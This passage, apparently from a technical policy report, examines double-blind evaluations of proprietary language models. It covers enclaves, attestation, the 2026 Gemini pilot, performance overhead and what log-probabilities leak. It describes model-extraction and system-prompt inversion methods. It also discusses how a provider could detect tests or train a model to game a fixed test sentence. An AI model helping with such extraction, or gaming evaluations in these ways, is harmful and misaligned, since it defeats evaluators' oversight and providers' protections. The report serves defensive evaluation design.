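In a log-probability test, the first overlap includes the token probabilities themselves. The second arises because the provider wants to check that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The easiest way to do this is to watch the evaluator's requests, which reveals the test questions to the provider.

Evaluators have good reason to hide their test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data for roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Bucknall and colleagues add that questions about subjects such as cyberattacks may themselves be dangerous if they leak.

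Test methods can also need to be kept secret. Bucknall and colleagues compare AI testing with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need such elaborate detection. Tests that score one fixed harmful sentence are especially easy to cheat, because a provider that knew the sentence could train the model to give it a very low probability and leave every paraphrase as likely as before.

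Many providers will promise some customers not to store their requests. Bucknall and colleagues say it isn't clear whether external evaluations use this option, or whether anyone could verify that a provider had kept the promise. The creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's interface.

However, keeping the test secret from the provider can make an audit less effective. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit from better access and more information about the model. That seems right for log-probability tests, because the provider's engineers can explain the tokenizer and the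 scoring function without seeing the questions.

### How an enclave hides data and identifies its software

The kind of enclave used for large models is a confidential virtual machine, a complete simulated computer that runs on a host's hardware but has memory the host can't read. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the processor reads encrypted data from memory, decrypts it, works on it in isolation from other software, and encrypts the result before writing it back. According to Trask and colleagues, the chip creates a new memory key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Anthropic notes that the hardware also disables debugging features, which an administrator could otherwise use to follow the program as it runs.

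Language models also need GPUs. Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the GPU's own memory stays unencrypted because the design treats the GPU package as a protected area. The system does encrypt the main memory and everything that travels between the processor and the GPU. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting for AI models.

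Encryption protects the prompts from the host, but it doesn't tell the evaluator which program will receive them. For that the evaluator needs attestation, a signed report from the hardware. Trask and colleagues describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the next layer before handing over control. The fingerprints cover the firmware, operating system and application, and changing any of these changes its fingerprint.
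2. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints. Its signing key derives from secrets burned in during manufacture, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
3. The report includes a public key that the enclave has just created, so that each party can open an encrypted connection that ends inside this particular enclave.
4. The evaluator and the provider each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the ones they expect. They also check that the report contains a random number they have just sent, which rules out an old report.
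5. If everything matches, the evaluator sends the prompts and the provider sends the weights.

To match a fingerprint to published source code, the evaluator needs reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same fingerprint. Without them, the evaluator can tell that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software but can't independently confirm which one.

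Attestation also misses anything that the enclave loads after taking the fingerprints. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes this flaw in a system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages privately. The system read some configuration files after the fingerprints were taken, so a malicious insider could have used those files to load harmful code while the fingerprints still matched. Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them serious, and Meta changed the system in response. An evaluator should therefore ask for a list of every file the enclave reads after it starts, and budget for an independent security review.

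### Approving code without seeing all of it

A correctly attested program could still copy the prompts to the provider, so both parties have to examine the code before they release anything. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, enter their balances and receive only the answer.

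In the millionaires' problem, both parties can read the whole program, but in an evaluation, the provider's code may reveal the model's architecture and the evaluator's code may reveal how the test works. Trask and colleagues note that even secret model code consists mostly of calls to public functions, such as adding two arrays in PyTorch. The provider can therefore redact the sensitive parts, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that the redacted code calls only functions on an approved list. If nothing on the list can send data over a network, the redacted code can't leak the prompts. The evaluator can redact its own code in the same way if the list also excludes functions that could expose the model.

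PySyft, an open-source program from the non-profit OpenMined, manages the exchange. One party starts and pays for the enclave and can switch it off, but has no other privilege. Each side can upload a fake version of its model or dataset so that the other can write and test compatible code. They then upload the real versions and review each other's code. The enclave runs the code only after both approve it, and sends the result to whichever party they named in advance.

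For a log-probability test, the approved code could be little more than the scoring script shown earlier. The provider would see what kind of number leaves the enclave, and the evaluator would know that the prompts stay inside.

### The 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

On 27 August 2026, Google announced the first use of this approach on a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a "frontier class" model. That label is generous, since Flash Lite is a lightweight model from a generation Google has replaced. But its weights are a trade secret, and the prompts were unpublished.

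The enclave ran on Google Cloud's Confidential Space. The machine used Intel's TDX, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and one NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google streamed the weights into the enclave and ran the model with its own serving software, and PySyft managed the approvals.

AVERI ran one test with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and were meant to elicit harmful material on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test, then decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. In a separate test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft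 used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses in either case.

The technical paper reports that the system worked, but it gives no safety scores, number of prompts or measured running time. Its authors come from the organisations that took part, but they disclose three weaknesses.

The most important departure from the plan concerns Google's code. The plan required the hidden parts of the model code to use only approved public functions, but Gemini relied on proprietary ones, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect or check all the code that handled its prompts. Google told AVERI about this before or during the project, and AVERI accepted it.

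An evaluator also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly. Google publishes the system's source code and expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so compiling the source can't produce the same fingerprint.

Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. In the pilot, Google also ran the cloud, owned the model and supplied code that nobody else could fully inspect. This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that a cloud company would have to collude with a chip maker to cheat a customer. The enclave still made it much harder for a Google employee to read the prompts by accident or out of curiosity, but it offered less protection against a deliberate effort by Google. OpenMined's statement that Google "was unable" to see the prompts is therefore stronger than the setup supports.

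A later test could fix part of this by using other verifiers. Census Labs has used verification services from Intel and NVIDIA to examine attestation on early versions of Google's TDX and H100 machines. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system that runs on the same types of chip and lets users verify the roots of trust separately. In a test with Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model, the system increased GPU processing time by less than 10%. Moving the test to another company's cloud would also help, but Google would then have to trust a competitor with its encrypted weights.

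AVERI and Singapore's institute received text, so the pilot doesn't show that target-token scoring works in such an enclave. Trask and colleagues say that many evaluators require access to weights for evaluations such as "token-level log-likelihood audits", and that usually only people with close ties to the provider get it. An enclave should make that access unnecessary, because approved code can read the logits while the weights stay inside. The changes needed are modest on paper. Google's serving software would need a function that scores supplied text, and both sides would have to approve the code that returns the scores.

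### Two earlier trials

OpenMined had tried the process on a much smaller scale in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used the openly available GPT-2 in place of an Anthropic model and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

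With everyone on the same call, the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds from writing the code to receiving the result. Moving the data, running the model and returning the answer took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Participants asked for a simpler sign that the system was secure, like the padlock in a web browser. The external researcher could see the model's full architecture, which wouldn't be acceptable for a closed model. The team suggested nnsight as one way to hide it.

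Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, focused on what happens after the test. Their enclave computes a fingerprint of the model, the test code and the questions, signs a statement linking them to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log. If the provider later serves customers from an enclave, a customer can check that the model there has the same fingerprint as the one the auditor tested.

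The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so the researchers compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits per weight and ran it on ordinary processors. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversation. The compressed model got 51.4 per cent of the knowledge questions right in the enclave, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the compression and a difference in context size.

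It was also slow, at 1.84 tokens a second compared with 202 on the GPU. The paper's summary gives the cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second figure seems too low, because the paper's price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, a factor of about 48. Ordinary processors without an enclave cost $2.61, which is about 21.7 times the GPU price.

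| | 2024 trial | *Attestable Audits* (2025) | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, open | Llama-3.1-8B, open, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, proprietary |
| Test data | Five rows of CAMEL-bio | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Unpublished AILuminate and Singapore AISI prompts |
| Hardware | AMD processor and H100 | Amazon Nitro, no GPU | Intel processor and H100 |
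| Main contribution | Showed how two organisations could approve a joint run | Linked a signed result to a particular model and test | Protected a real proprietary model and real secret prompts |
| Main gap | Nothing secret at stake; architecture visible | Slow, and only small models | Some Google code closed to inspection |

### What the protection costs in speed

The 2026 pilot's paper says its hardware adds less than 5 per cent to computing time. This figure comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, the GPU's maker, not from timings of Gemini. Later independent and commercial tests have produced a much wider range.

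| Test | Hardware and model | Effect of turning the protection on |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's figure, cited for the pilot | H100 | Under 5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 generation, several models | Under 7% in typical use |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100, Mistral-7B | 17.7% fewer tokens a second; first token 21.8% later |
| Same study | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% fewer tokens a second; first token 27.8% later |
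| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Eight H200s, GLM-5.1 | 6.7% slower in ordinary use; 33.4% with tools that read activations |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% when well configured; 30–40% with standard software |
| Verma and Drean | B300, several models | From about 1% to over 100% more time per token |

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, gave the early estimate closest to NVIDIA's. The less favourable figures for a single GPU come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which used the same kind of GPU and memory encryption as the pilot. A 21.1 per cent fall in throughput means the same job takes about 27 per cent longer. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, attribute most of the slowdown they saw with standard software to avoidable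 settings. Their employer, Confidential.ai, sells enclaves, as does Verma and Drean's, so both pairs have an interest in showing that the slowdown is manageable. Even so, Verma and Drean published results in which the time per token as much as doubled.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran on Tinfoil's platform with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model of about 744 billion parameters. The test is useful because it separates the possible causes of overhead. The paper reports an overhead of 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use and 33 to 38 per cent with vLLM-Lens, the add-on mentioned earlier that reads a model's activations. These figures come from the seller's account, so a regulator planning a budget should ask Pour Demain for its technical brief.

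Reading the activations added little time in itself. In the more detailed set of timings, vLLM slowed by 11.1 per cent under normal settings and by 38.3 per cent with the vLLM-Lens add-on, which has to run in a special mode called eager mode. When the testers removed vLLM-Lens but kept eager mode, vLLM still slowed by 33.1 per cent.

The GPU acts only on instructions from the processor, and generating one token takes hundreds of them or more. Each instruction crosses the encrypted link between the two chips. Verma and Drean found that issuing one instruction on a B300 took 26 microseconds with the protection on, compared with 7.4 with it off. Software normally avoids most of this delay by recording the instructions once and replaying the whole sequence with a single command. It can't do this in eager mode, so every instruction is delayed. Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed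 in either case.

A log-probability test needs no hooks to read activations, so it can use the faster mode. It also avoids most of the work of generating text, which requires the model to run once for each new token and send data back to the processor every time. Scoring a supplied sentence takes a single pass. The overhead of target-token scoring should therefore be closer to 5 to 7 per cent than to 33 to 38 per cent, although this is an inference because none of these studies timed it.

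Some evidence supports this. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on H200s the penalty shrinks as batches and input texts get larger. On a single B300 running eight requests at once, Verma and Drean found that throughput loss fell from 22 to 11 per cent when they moved from short texts to long ones.

In the H100 study, however, the time to the first token rose by more than 20 per cent for both models. Most of that time is spent reading the prompt, which is the part of ordinary use most like scoring. The study sent requests at a fixed rate, so small delays on each one may account for much of the increase, whereas an evaluator can send prompts in large batches. Still, the result is a good reason to time a few thousand prompts before agreeing to a deadline.

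The difference may not matter much in practice. The sample request to a provider involved 600,000 scorings, which would take about 14 hours at the speed measured for OPT-66B on NDIF. A 7 per cent overhead would add one hour, and a 38 per cent overhead would add a little over five. Even if the enclave doubled the time, the test would take 28 hours. The overhead would add more time to tests of reasoning models, because the model has to generate many chains of thought before it scores an answer.

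Trask and colleagues say that double-blind tests now depend more on legal agreements and code review than on computing. An evaluator with 20 business days of access should therefore have both sides approve the code before that period begins.

### Whom each side still has to trust

Chip makers don't promise that an enclave will withstand someone with physical access to the machine. ANSSI notes that such a person may be able to read and change memory, intercept traffic between components and, in the most sophisticated attacks, extract secrets from the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues cite several kinds of published attack, including some that infer secrets from how a chip behaves and some that interfere with how it addresses memory. ANSSI concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out a targeted attack. It advises users who face that threat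 to choose a host they trust or use their own dedicated hardware.

Who hosts the enclave still matters, because a provider or evaluator that hosts it has physical access to the machine holding the other side's secrets. A neutral cloud company has less motive to attack, but both sides then depend on the company's physical security.

A provider would probably not risk a scandal by attacking its own servers to read a few thousand questions from an ordinary benchmark, so an enclave plus a contract with penalties seems adequate for that case. But if the prompts contain classified information about weapons, a government may reasonably insist on using its own building and hardware.

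Trusting the manufacturer is harder to avoid. Anyone who stole the secrets behind its certificates could forge attestation reports. The lowest layers of software are also closed, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every customer, which prevents a cloud operator from giving one victim a weakened version. That doesn't protect against a flaw that affects every chip. ANSSI also notes that, by October 2025, no confidential computing platform had passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international security standard.

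Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several manufacturers, which makes the result more trustworthy because a forger would have to defeat all of them. But it also weakens secrecy, because breaking any one enclave could leak the prompts or the weights. An evaluator could limit the damage by running the secret prompts on one manufacturer's hardware and repeating only harmless, disposable prompts on another's.

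Specialists disagree about how ready the technology is, in large part because they have different threats in mind. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes an interface for controlled access to model internals, calls the underlying enclave technology "production-ready" but says that the evaluation software still has to be built and tested. ANSSI is more cautious, and found in 2025 that users lacked mature software for connecting attestation to the release of secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes a middle position, describing a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that organisations have put in place.

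### Models too large for one GPU

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model need about a terabyte, more than twelve times the memory of one H100. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need protected clusters of many machines, and call building them the next milestone.

Researchers have already made some progress with tests on open-weight models. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, and Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, each across eight GPUs in one machine. The GPUs in such a machine constantly exchange partial results, and the protection adds roughly 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange, so the slowdown grows as a model is split across more GPUs. With 128 simultaneous requests, Kimi K2.6 kept 73 per cent of its normal speed on four GPUs and 68 per cent on eight. With one request at a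 time, it kept only 59 per cent on four and 46 per cent on eight.

NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, send data between GPUs unencrypted, while the newer Blackwell chips encrypt it. A provider worried about physical attacks on its weights would have a reason to insist on Blackwell, even though Verma and Drean found that Hopper usually lost less speed.

On a cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could also reveal something about the model's design to an observer who can't read the messages, as the 2024 team noticed. An evaluator who needs a result soon could ask for a test on the largest model that fits in one machine, but the provider's most capable model may be too large.

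### Cryptographic alternatives

Three cryptographic methods could reduce or remove the need to trust a chip maker. They protect different things, and only some hide the evaluator's questions.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing them. This would give an evaluator strong evidence that a log-probability was computed correctly. But the provider can read the prompt, because it runs the model as usual. Bucknall and colleagues looked at two proposals for auditing models with such proofs and found that both assume the provider can see the whole audit. The method is also slow, and Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as "orders of magnitude slower" than their own, which produced fewer than two tokens a second.

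With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator would encrypt the prompts, the provider would run the model on them without being able to read them, and the evaluator would decrypt the result. The weights would stay with the provider. On its own, the method doesn't prove that the provider used the right model. Common schemes handle addition and multiplication well but have to approximate other functions, including the exponentials and division in the softmax. An evaluator would have to check that the approximation doesn't distort the very low probabilities that matter in tests for rare outputs.

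In secure multi-party computation, two or more computers each hold a piece of the prompts and the weights that is meaningless by itself, and they exchange messages to compute the score together. The prompts and weights stay secret as long as the computers don't pool their pieces, so the parties have to trust that at least some of the operators are independent. Protecting against an operator that departs from the procedure requires a stronger version that takes more computing. Running a large model involves so many steps that exchanging the messages can take much longer than the calculations.

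| Method | Hides prompts from the provider | Hides weights from the evaluator | Shows which model ran | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the signed report covers the weights | Chip maker, host's physical security, approved code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No, in the audit proposals that Bucknall and colleagues examined | Yes | Yes, for weights the provider has committed to | Cryptography |
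| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes, apart from what the scores reveal | No, unless combined with a proof | Cryptography |
| Multi-party computation | Yes | Yes, apart from what the scores reveal | Only in versions that detect cheating | Operators that don't collude |

OpenMined, which has worked on these methods since 2017, says that the component techniques have matured but have been difficult to combine into practical systems. A provider that offers one of these methods instead of an enclave should supply timings for target-token scoring on a model of similar size. A demonstration on a model as small as GPT-2 would not show that 600,000 scorings could finish within 20 business days.

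## What the returned numbers reveal and how to limit it

A secure enclave stops outsiders from reading what is inside it, but it does not limit what the program running there returns. Even if both sides have approved the code and it returns only the agreed log-probabilities, those numbers can reveal things the provider meant to keep secret.

Log-probabilities can reveal the model's width and a version of its last layer. They can also help someone train a copy, reconstruct a hidden prompt or find traces of personal data in the training text. These risks are serious for a public interface, where any paying customer can send millions of requests. When a known evaluator runs one agreed test, the risk depends mostly on how many different tokens the evaluator may score and the form of the returned results.

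### Why log-probabilities leak

Before it predicts a token, a model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the hidden dimension, a design detail that closed providers often keep to themselves. The final layer stores one weight for each combination of a token and a number in the list. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the numbers by that token's weights and adds up the results. With g for the hidden state, W for the table of weights and z for the logits:

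z = W × g

Suppose the imaginary model from the pillow example had a hidden dimension of only 2, and call the two numbers a and b. The weights below would produce the logits given earlier:

| Next token | How the model gets the logit | Pillow prompt (a = 5, b = 4) | Another prompt (a = 3, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| clothes | a | 5 | 3 |
| towels | b | 4 | 1 |
| leaves | 2a − 2b | 2 | 4 |
| water | 3a − 4b | −1 | 5 |

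An outsider who sees only the logits, not the weights, would notice after enough prompts that the scores for "leaves" and "water" are each a fixed combination of the scores for "clothes" and "towels". Two independent numbers therefore determine all four scores, so the table of scores has a rank of 2, which is the hidden dimension.

Real models follow the same pattern. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192 (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). Returning log-probabilities instead of logits hardly helps the provider, because the differences between tokens' values are the same in both.

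### What researchers extracted in 2024

Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried this on five OpenAI models with OpenAI's permission. The interface returned the five most likely tokens at each position and let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, a setting called "logit bias". By combining the two features, the researchers could get scores for tokens outside the top five.

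| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. Each recovered layer was the true layer multiplied by an unknown matrix, so the relationships between tokens were correct but the individual weights were not.

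Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same leak. They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities from a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $1,000. The rank was between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the rank. From that they inferred about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models of that width have about that many. Each step is reasonable, but OpenAI has never published a figure to check them against.

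The term "model stealing" overstates these results. The final layer of the largest LLaMA model holds 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 262 million, or 0.4 per cent of the model's 65 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach any other layer and no immediate practical consequences of knowing this one. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the benefits of such methods outweigh the harm, since customers can use them to detect unannounced changes to a model. A provider is entitled to keep its model's width secret, but the width is worth far less than the weights.

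OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response to Carlini and colleagues' work, to block the extraction or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already removed target-token scoring in 2023, a change that matters more to evaluators. Until then, customers could get the log-probability of every token in a text they supplied by requesting log-probabilities with a setting called "echo", which repeats the prompt in the response. It is unclear whether extraction was the reason for this change, or for the later decisions by Google and OpenAI to drop log-probabilities from their newest models.

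Some of the defences proposed in 2024 would not hinder an evaluator. A provider can remove logit bias, which target-token scoring doesn't need. It can also disguise the model's width. Carlini and colleagues made the smallest GPT-2 look 1,024 numbers wide instead of 768 by adding random dimensions too weak to change its predictions noticeably. An evaluator interested in very rare outputs should still ask the provider to measure how the added dimensions affect low probabilities.

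However, target-token scoring reopens the leak that removing logit bias would close, because it returns the score of any token the user names. A provider that offered it to every customer without limits would have the same problem OpenAI had in 2024. Providers can fairly object to doing so, and the evaluator needs to show that the proposed test uses far fewer scores than extraction requires.

### How many scores the leak requires

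In the four-word example, an outsider needs scores for at least three tokens after each of three prompts. With only two prompts, some combination of "clothes" and "towels" will nearly always match "leaves" by chance. A third prompt shows whether the same combination holds. For a hidden dimension of h, the smallest useful table therefore has h + 1 rows (prompts) and h + 1 columns (tokens). Log-probabilities require one more column to cancel out the constant that the softmax subtracts.

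If the hidden dimension is 8,192, the table holds 8,193 × 8,193 scores, or just over 67 million. A test of 10,000 questions with four options each returns 40,000 scores, about 1,700 times fewer.

The shape of the table protects the provider even more than the total does. If the options are the labels A, B, C and D, the table has only four columns, so its rank can't exceed 4. Ten million such questions would reveal no more about the hidden dimension than ten would. If the options are longer texts, each returned number is a sum of scores from several different contexts and doesn't fit into the table. The rare-output test in the sample request to a provider scores one fixed sentence after 100,000 prompts, so it produces a single column.

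This calculation assumes that the model has an ordinary final layer, that the outsider knows nothing about the model's weights beforehand, and that the interface returns only the scores requested. The last assumption fails if the interface returns full logits. About 8,200 sets of full logits are enough to find the dimension, and an evaluator who asked for them in the rare-output test would receive 1.2 million sets.

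The result also changes if the evaluator may choose any tokens. The sample request allowed 100 requests a minute for 20 business days, or about 4 million requests over four calendar weeks.

| Scores returned per request | Hidden dimension | Time to fill the table at 100 requests a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 466 days |
| 1 | 2,048 | 29 days |
| 17 | 8,192 | 27 days |
| 8,194 | 8,192 | 82 minutes |

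A query budget that protects a large model may therefore fail to protect a small one, and any budget fails if each request can return thousands of scores. It works better to limit how many different next tokens the evaluator may score after the same prompt. With a cap of 100, the evaluator never gets enough scores from one prompt to test a guess about the dimension, because many hidden states would match 100 scores equally well. Park and colleagues' measure of how a jailbreak unfolds uses about 100 fixed words, so even that test would roughly fit within the cap.

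Carlini and colleagues considered a similar limit for logit bias and listed several drawbacks. A threshold derived from the model's hidden dimension could reveal that dimension. The provider would also have to track every user's requests, and an attacker could evade the limit by opening many accounts. These problems matter for a public service, but a regulator's test has one known user, and a cap of 100 is too far below the hidden dimension of any large model to reveal it.

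The provider's software would have to count by the text before the scored token, because the same prompt can appear at the start of many longer ones. In a double-blind test the provider can't read the prompts, so the counter has to run inside the enclave as part of the approved code.

### Copies, hidden prompts and personal data

A competitor can train a new model to imitate an existing one, a technique called distillation. The output alone shows only that the existing model wrote "clothes". The full probabilities also show that "towels" came second and that "leaves" was twenty times as likely as "water", so the new model can learn more from each position. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, extracting the final layer reduces the requests needed for one full set of probabilities from about 25,000 to about 800.

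A test that returns one total per prompt gives a competitor very little to train on. Competitors can also distill a model from ordinary text, which anyone can buy through the public interface, so a provider that sells millions of answers a day can't plausibly object that 600,000 totals would help them do it.

Hidden prompts are easier to expose because they affect every prediction. If a provider's system prompt tells a chatbot never to mention rival companies, the probabilities of those companies' names fall in every conversation. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed hidden prompts from the probabilities at several consecutive generated tokens. In one case, the method recovered 60 per cent of the prompts word for word, compared with 17 per cent for the best earlier method.

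That result should concern evaluators too. The provider may want to inspect everything that leaves the enclave for weights. If that includes full probabilities, the provider could use them to reconstruct the secret test questions. The enclave should therefore encrypt the results so that only the evaluator can read them, or return too little for anyone to reconstruct a question.

Log-probabilities can expose personal data because models tend to assign high probability to text they have memorised. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, include membership inference among the threats from detailed query responses. Membership inference uses a model's outputs to judge whether a particular record was in its training data. Someone who knew most of a person's address could check the log-probability of every possible house number and see whether one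 was unusually high.

The evidence on how well membership inference works is mixed. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that the usual methods barely beat guessing in most settings. But it tested open models that had mostly been trained on each document only once or a few times, and models memorise repeated text much more readily.

The calculation that shows whether a benchmark was in the training data could also show whether a medical record was. A provider can't protect such records by banning membership tests, because that would also ban contamination checks. The provider and evaluator have to agree on which texts the evaluator may score. For a contamination check, the approved code can compare the log-probabilities of different orderings of the benchmark file and return only the final p-value, which is evidence about the whole file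 but reveals almost nothing about any single line.

### What a bandwidth cap can catch

Bau also proposes limiting how much data can leave a closed model's server. Researchers using nnsight need to download very little, because they can do their calculations on the server. If the limit is low enough compared with the size of the model, he argues, stealing the weights would take the combined bandwidth of all users for many months or years, and a vigilant provider would notice.

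He gives no figures, but the argument holds for a one-terabyte model. Stealing it would take 4.6 hours at 60 megabytes a second, but 1,000 days under a cap of one gigabyte a day for all users together. A thief who settled for weights compressed from 16 bits to 4 would still need 250 days, which would give the provider plenty of time to notice. The cap has to apply to the total, because if each account had its own gigabyte a day, 100 accounts could take the full model in ten days.

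A log-probability test could run under a far stricter limit. Each result contains a total and a token count, which together take 8 bytes, so the 600,000 results in the sample request come to 4.8 megabytes. With a limit of 5 megabytes per evaluation, moving a terabyte would take 200,000 evaluations.

A cap does much less about small secrets:

| What leaves | Approximate size | Time at 1 GB a day | Fits within 5 MB? |
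|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 TB | 2.7 years | No |
| Final layer (128,256 tokens × 8,192, at 16 bits) | 2.1 GB | 2 days | No |
| Table of 67 million scores | 270 MB | 6 hours | No |
| Hidden system prompt of 2,000 words | 12 KB | 1 second | Yes |
| Hidden dimension, worked out on the server | 2 bytes | Instant | Yes |

The last row is a particular problem for remote execution. An evaluator who can run any code alongside the model doesn't need 67 million scores, because the code can look up the hidden dimension and return it as a single number. Any bandwidth limit strict enough to block that number would also block the test's own results. The provider therefore has to control what leaves as well as how much, either by approving the script in advance or by offering only a scoring endpoint.

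### What rounding and noise do to a rare-event estimate

A provider might offer to round the scores or add random noise to them instead of limiting how many the evaluator gets. Some kinds of rounding and noise are harmless, but others would ruin the test.

A harmful sentence with a total log-probability of −13.8 has a probability of about 1 in a million. Rounding the total to one decimal place changes the estimated probability by at most about 5 per cent. Rounding it to a whole number changes the estimate by at most 65 per cent, which is tolerable when the aim is to distinguish a one-in-a-million output from a one-in-a-thousand output.

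Rounding the tokens' log-probabilities before adding them up is much worse. In the earlier example of a sentence of 12 tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, each log-probability is −1.61. Rounded to −2, they add up to −24 instead of −19.3, which makes the sentence look 108 times less likely than it is. Rounding probabilities instead of log-probabilities can reduce the result to zero, since 1 in a million rounds to zero at four decimal places.

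Noise most distorts the highest scores, which matter most in a search for rare harm. Suppose the provider adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each total log-probability. An error of 1 changes a probability by a factor of 2.7. If the evaluator scores 100,000 prompts and the true probability is 1 in a million for every prompt, the largest error is typically about 4.4 standard deviations, so the worst prompt would appear to have a probability of about 1 in 12,000. Jones and colleagues based their forecasts on the ten highest scores, the ones most likely to be inflated by noise.

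The evaluator could average repeated measurements. With 100 repeats the typical error falls to about 10 per cent, but 100,000 prompts would then require 10 million requests, or 69 days at 100 a minute. If the provider added noise to the probability itself, with a standard deviation of only 0.001, measuring a 1-in-a-million output to within 10 per cent would take 100 million repeats. An evaluator without log-probabilities would need the same number of requests to estimate the probability by sampling outputs and counting.

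An outsider trying to extract the hidden dimension can also average out noise that changes with each request. Finlayson and colleagues faced a similar problem when OpenAI's servers returned one of several slightly different answers to the same prompt. Their workaround still worked, but it raised the estimated number of requests for a full set of probabilities from 25,000 to 133,000, assuming four variants. Light rounding also gives little protection. Carlini and colleagues recovered the hidden dimensions of open models running at 16-bit precision to within about 2. They think enough noise would prevent the extraction but could make the model less useful.

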